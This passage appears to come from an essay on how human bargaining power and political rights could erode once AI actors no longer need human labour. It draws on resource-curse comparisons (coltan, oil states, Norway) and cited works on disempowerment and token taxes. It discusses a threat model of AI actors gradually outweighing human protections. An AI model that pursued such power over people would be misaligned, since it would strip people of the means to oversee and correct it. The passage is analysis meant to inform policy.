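For now, AI actors need people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. Drago and Laine think people might keep doing paid manual work until robots improve. During this period, the people who run power stations, build chips or serve in armies can strike or refuse orders, and a company or state that relies on AI still has customers or taxpayers to lose.

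Their protection could weaken well before the period ends. AI could draw a government's attention away from citizens who are still productive, much as the coltan boom drew Congolese armed groups away from villages that could still have paid taxes. The effect would also be uneven, since an electrician might keep her bargaining power for years after a programmer lost his.

Once AI actors no longer need human labour, people would have to rely on friendly AIs, enforceable ownership or political rights for protection. In response to the fear of disempowerment, *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will still be able to vote, regulate AI and redistribute income to those who lose their jobs. But somebody would have to be able to enforce those rights against AI actors.

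The history of oil states suggests that such protections work better if people establish them early. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. For the same reason, *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should start taxing the use of AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But Norway still had human judges, tax officials and soldiers after it found oil, whereas AI could replace the people who would have to enforce such a tax.
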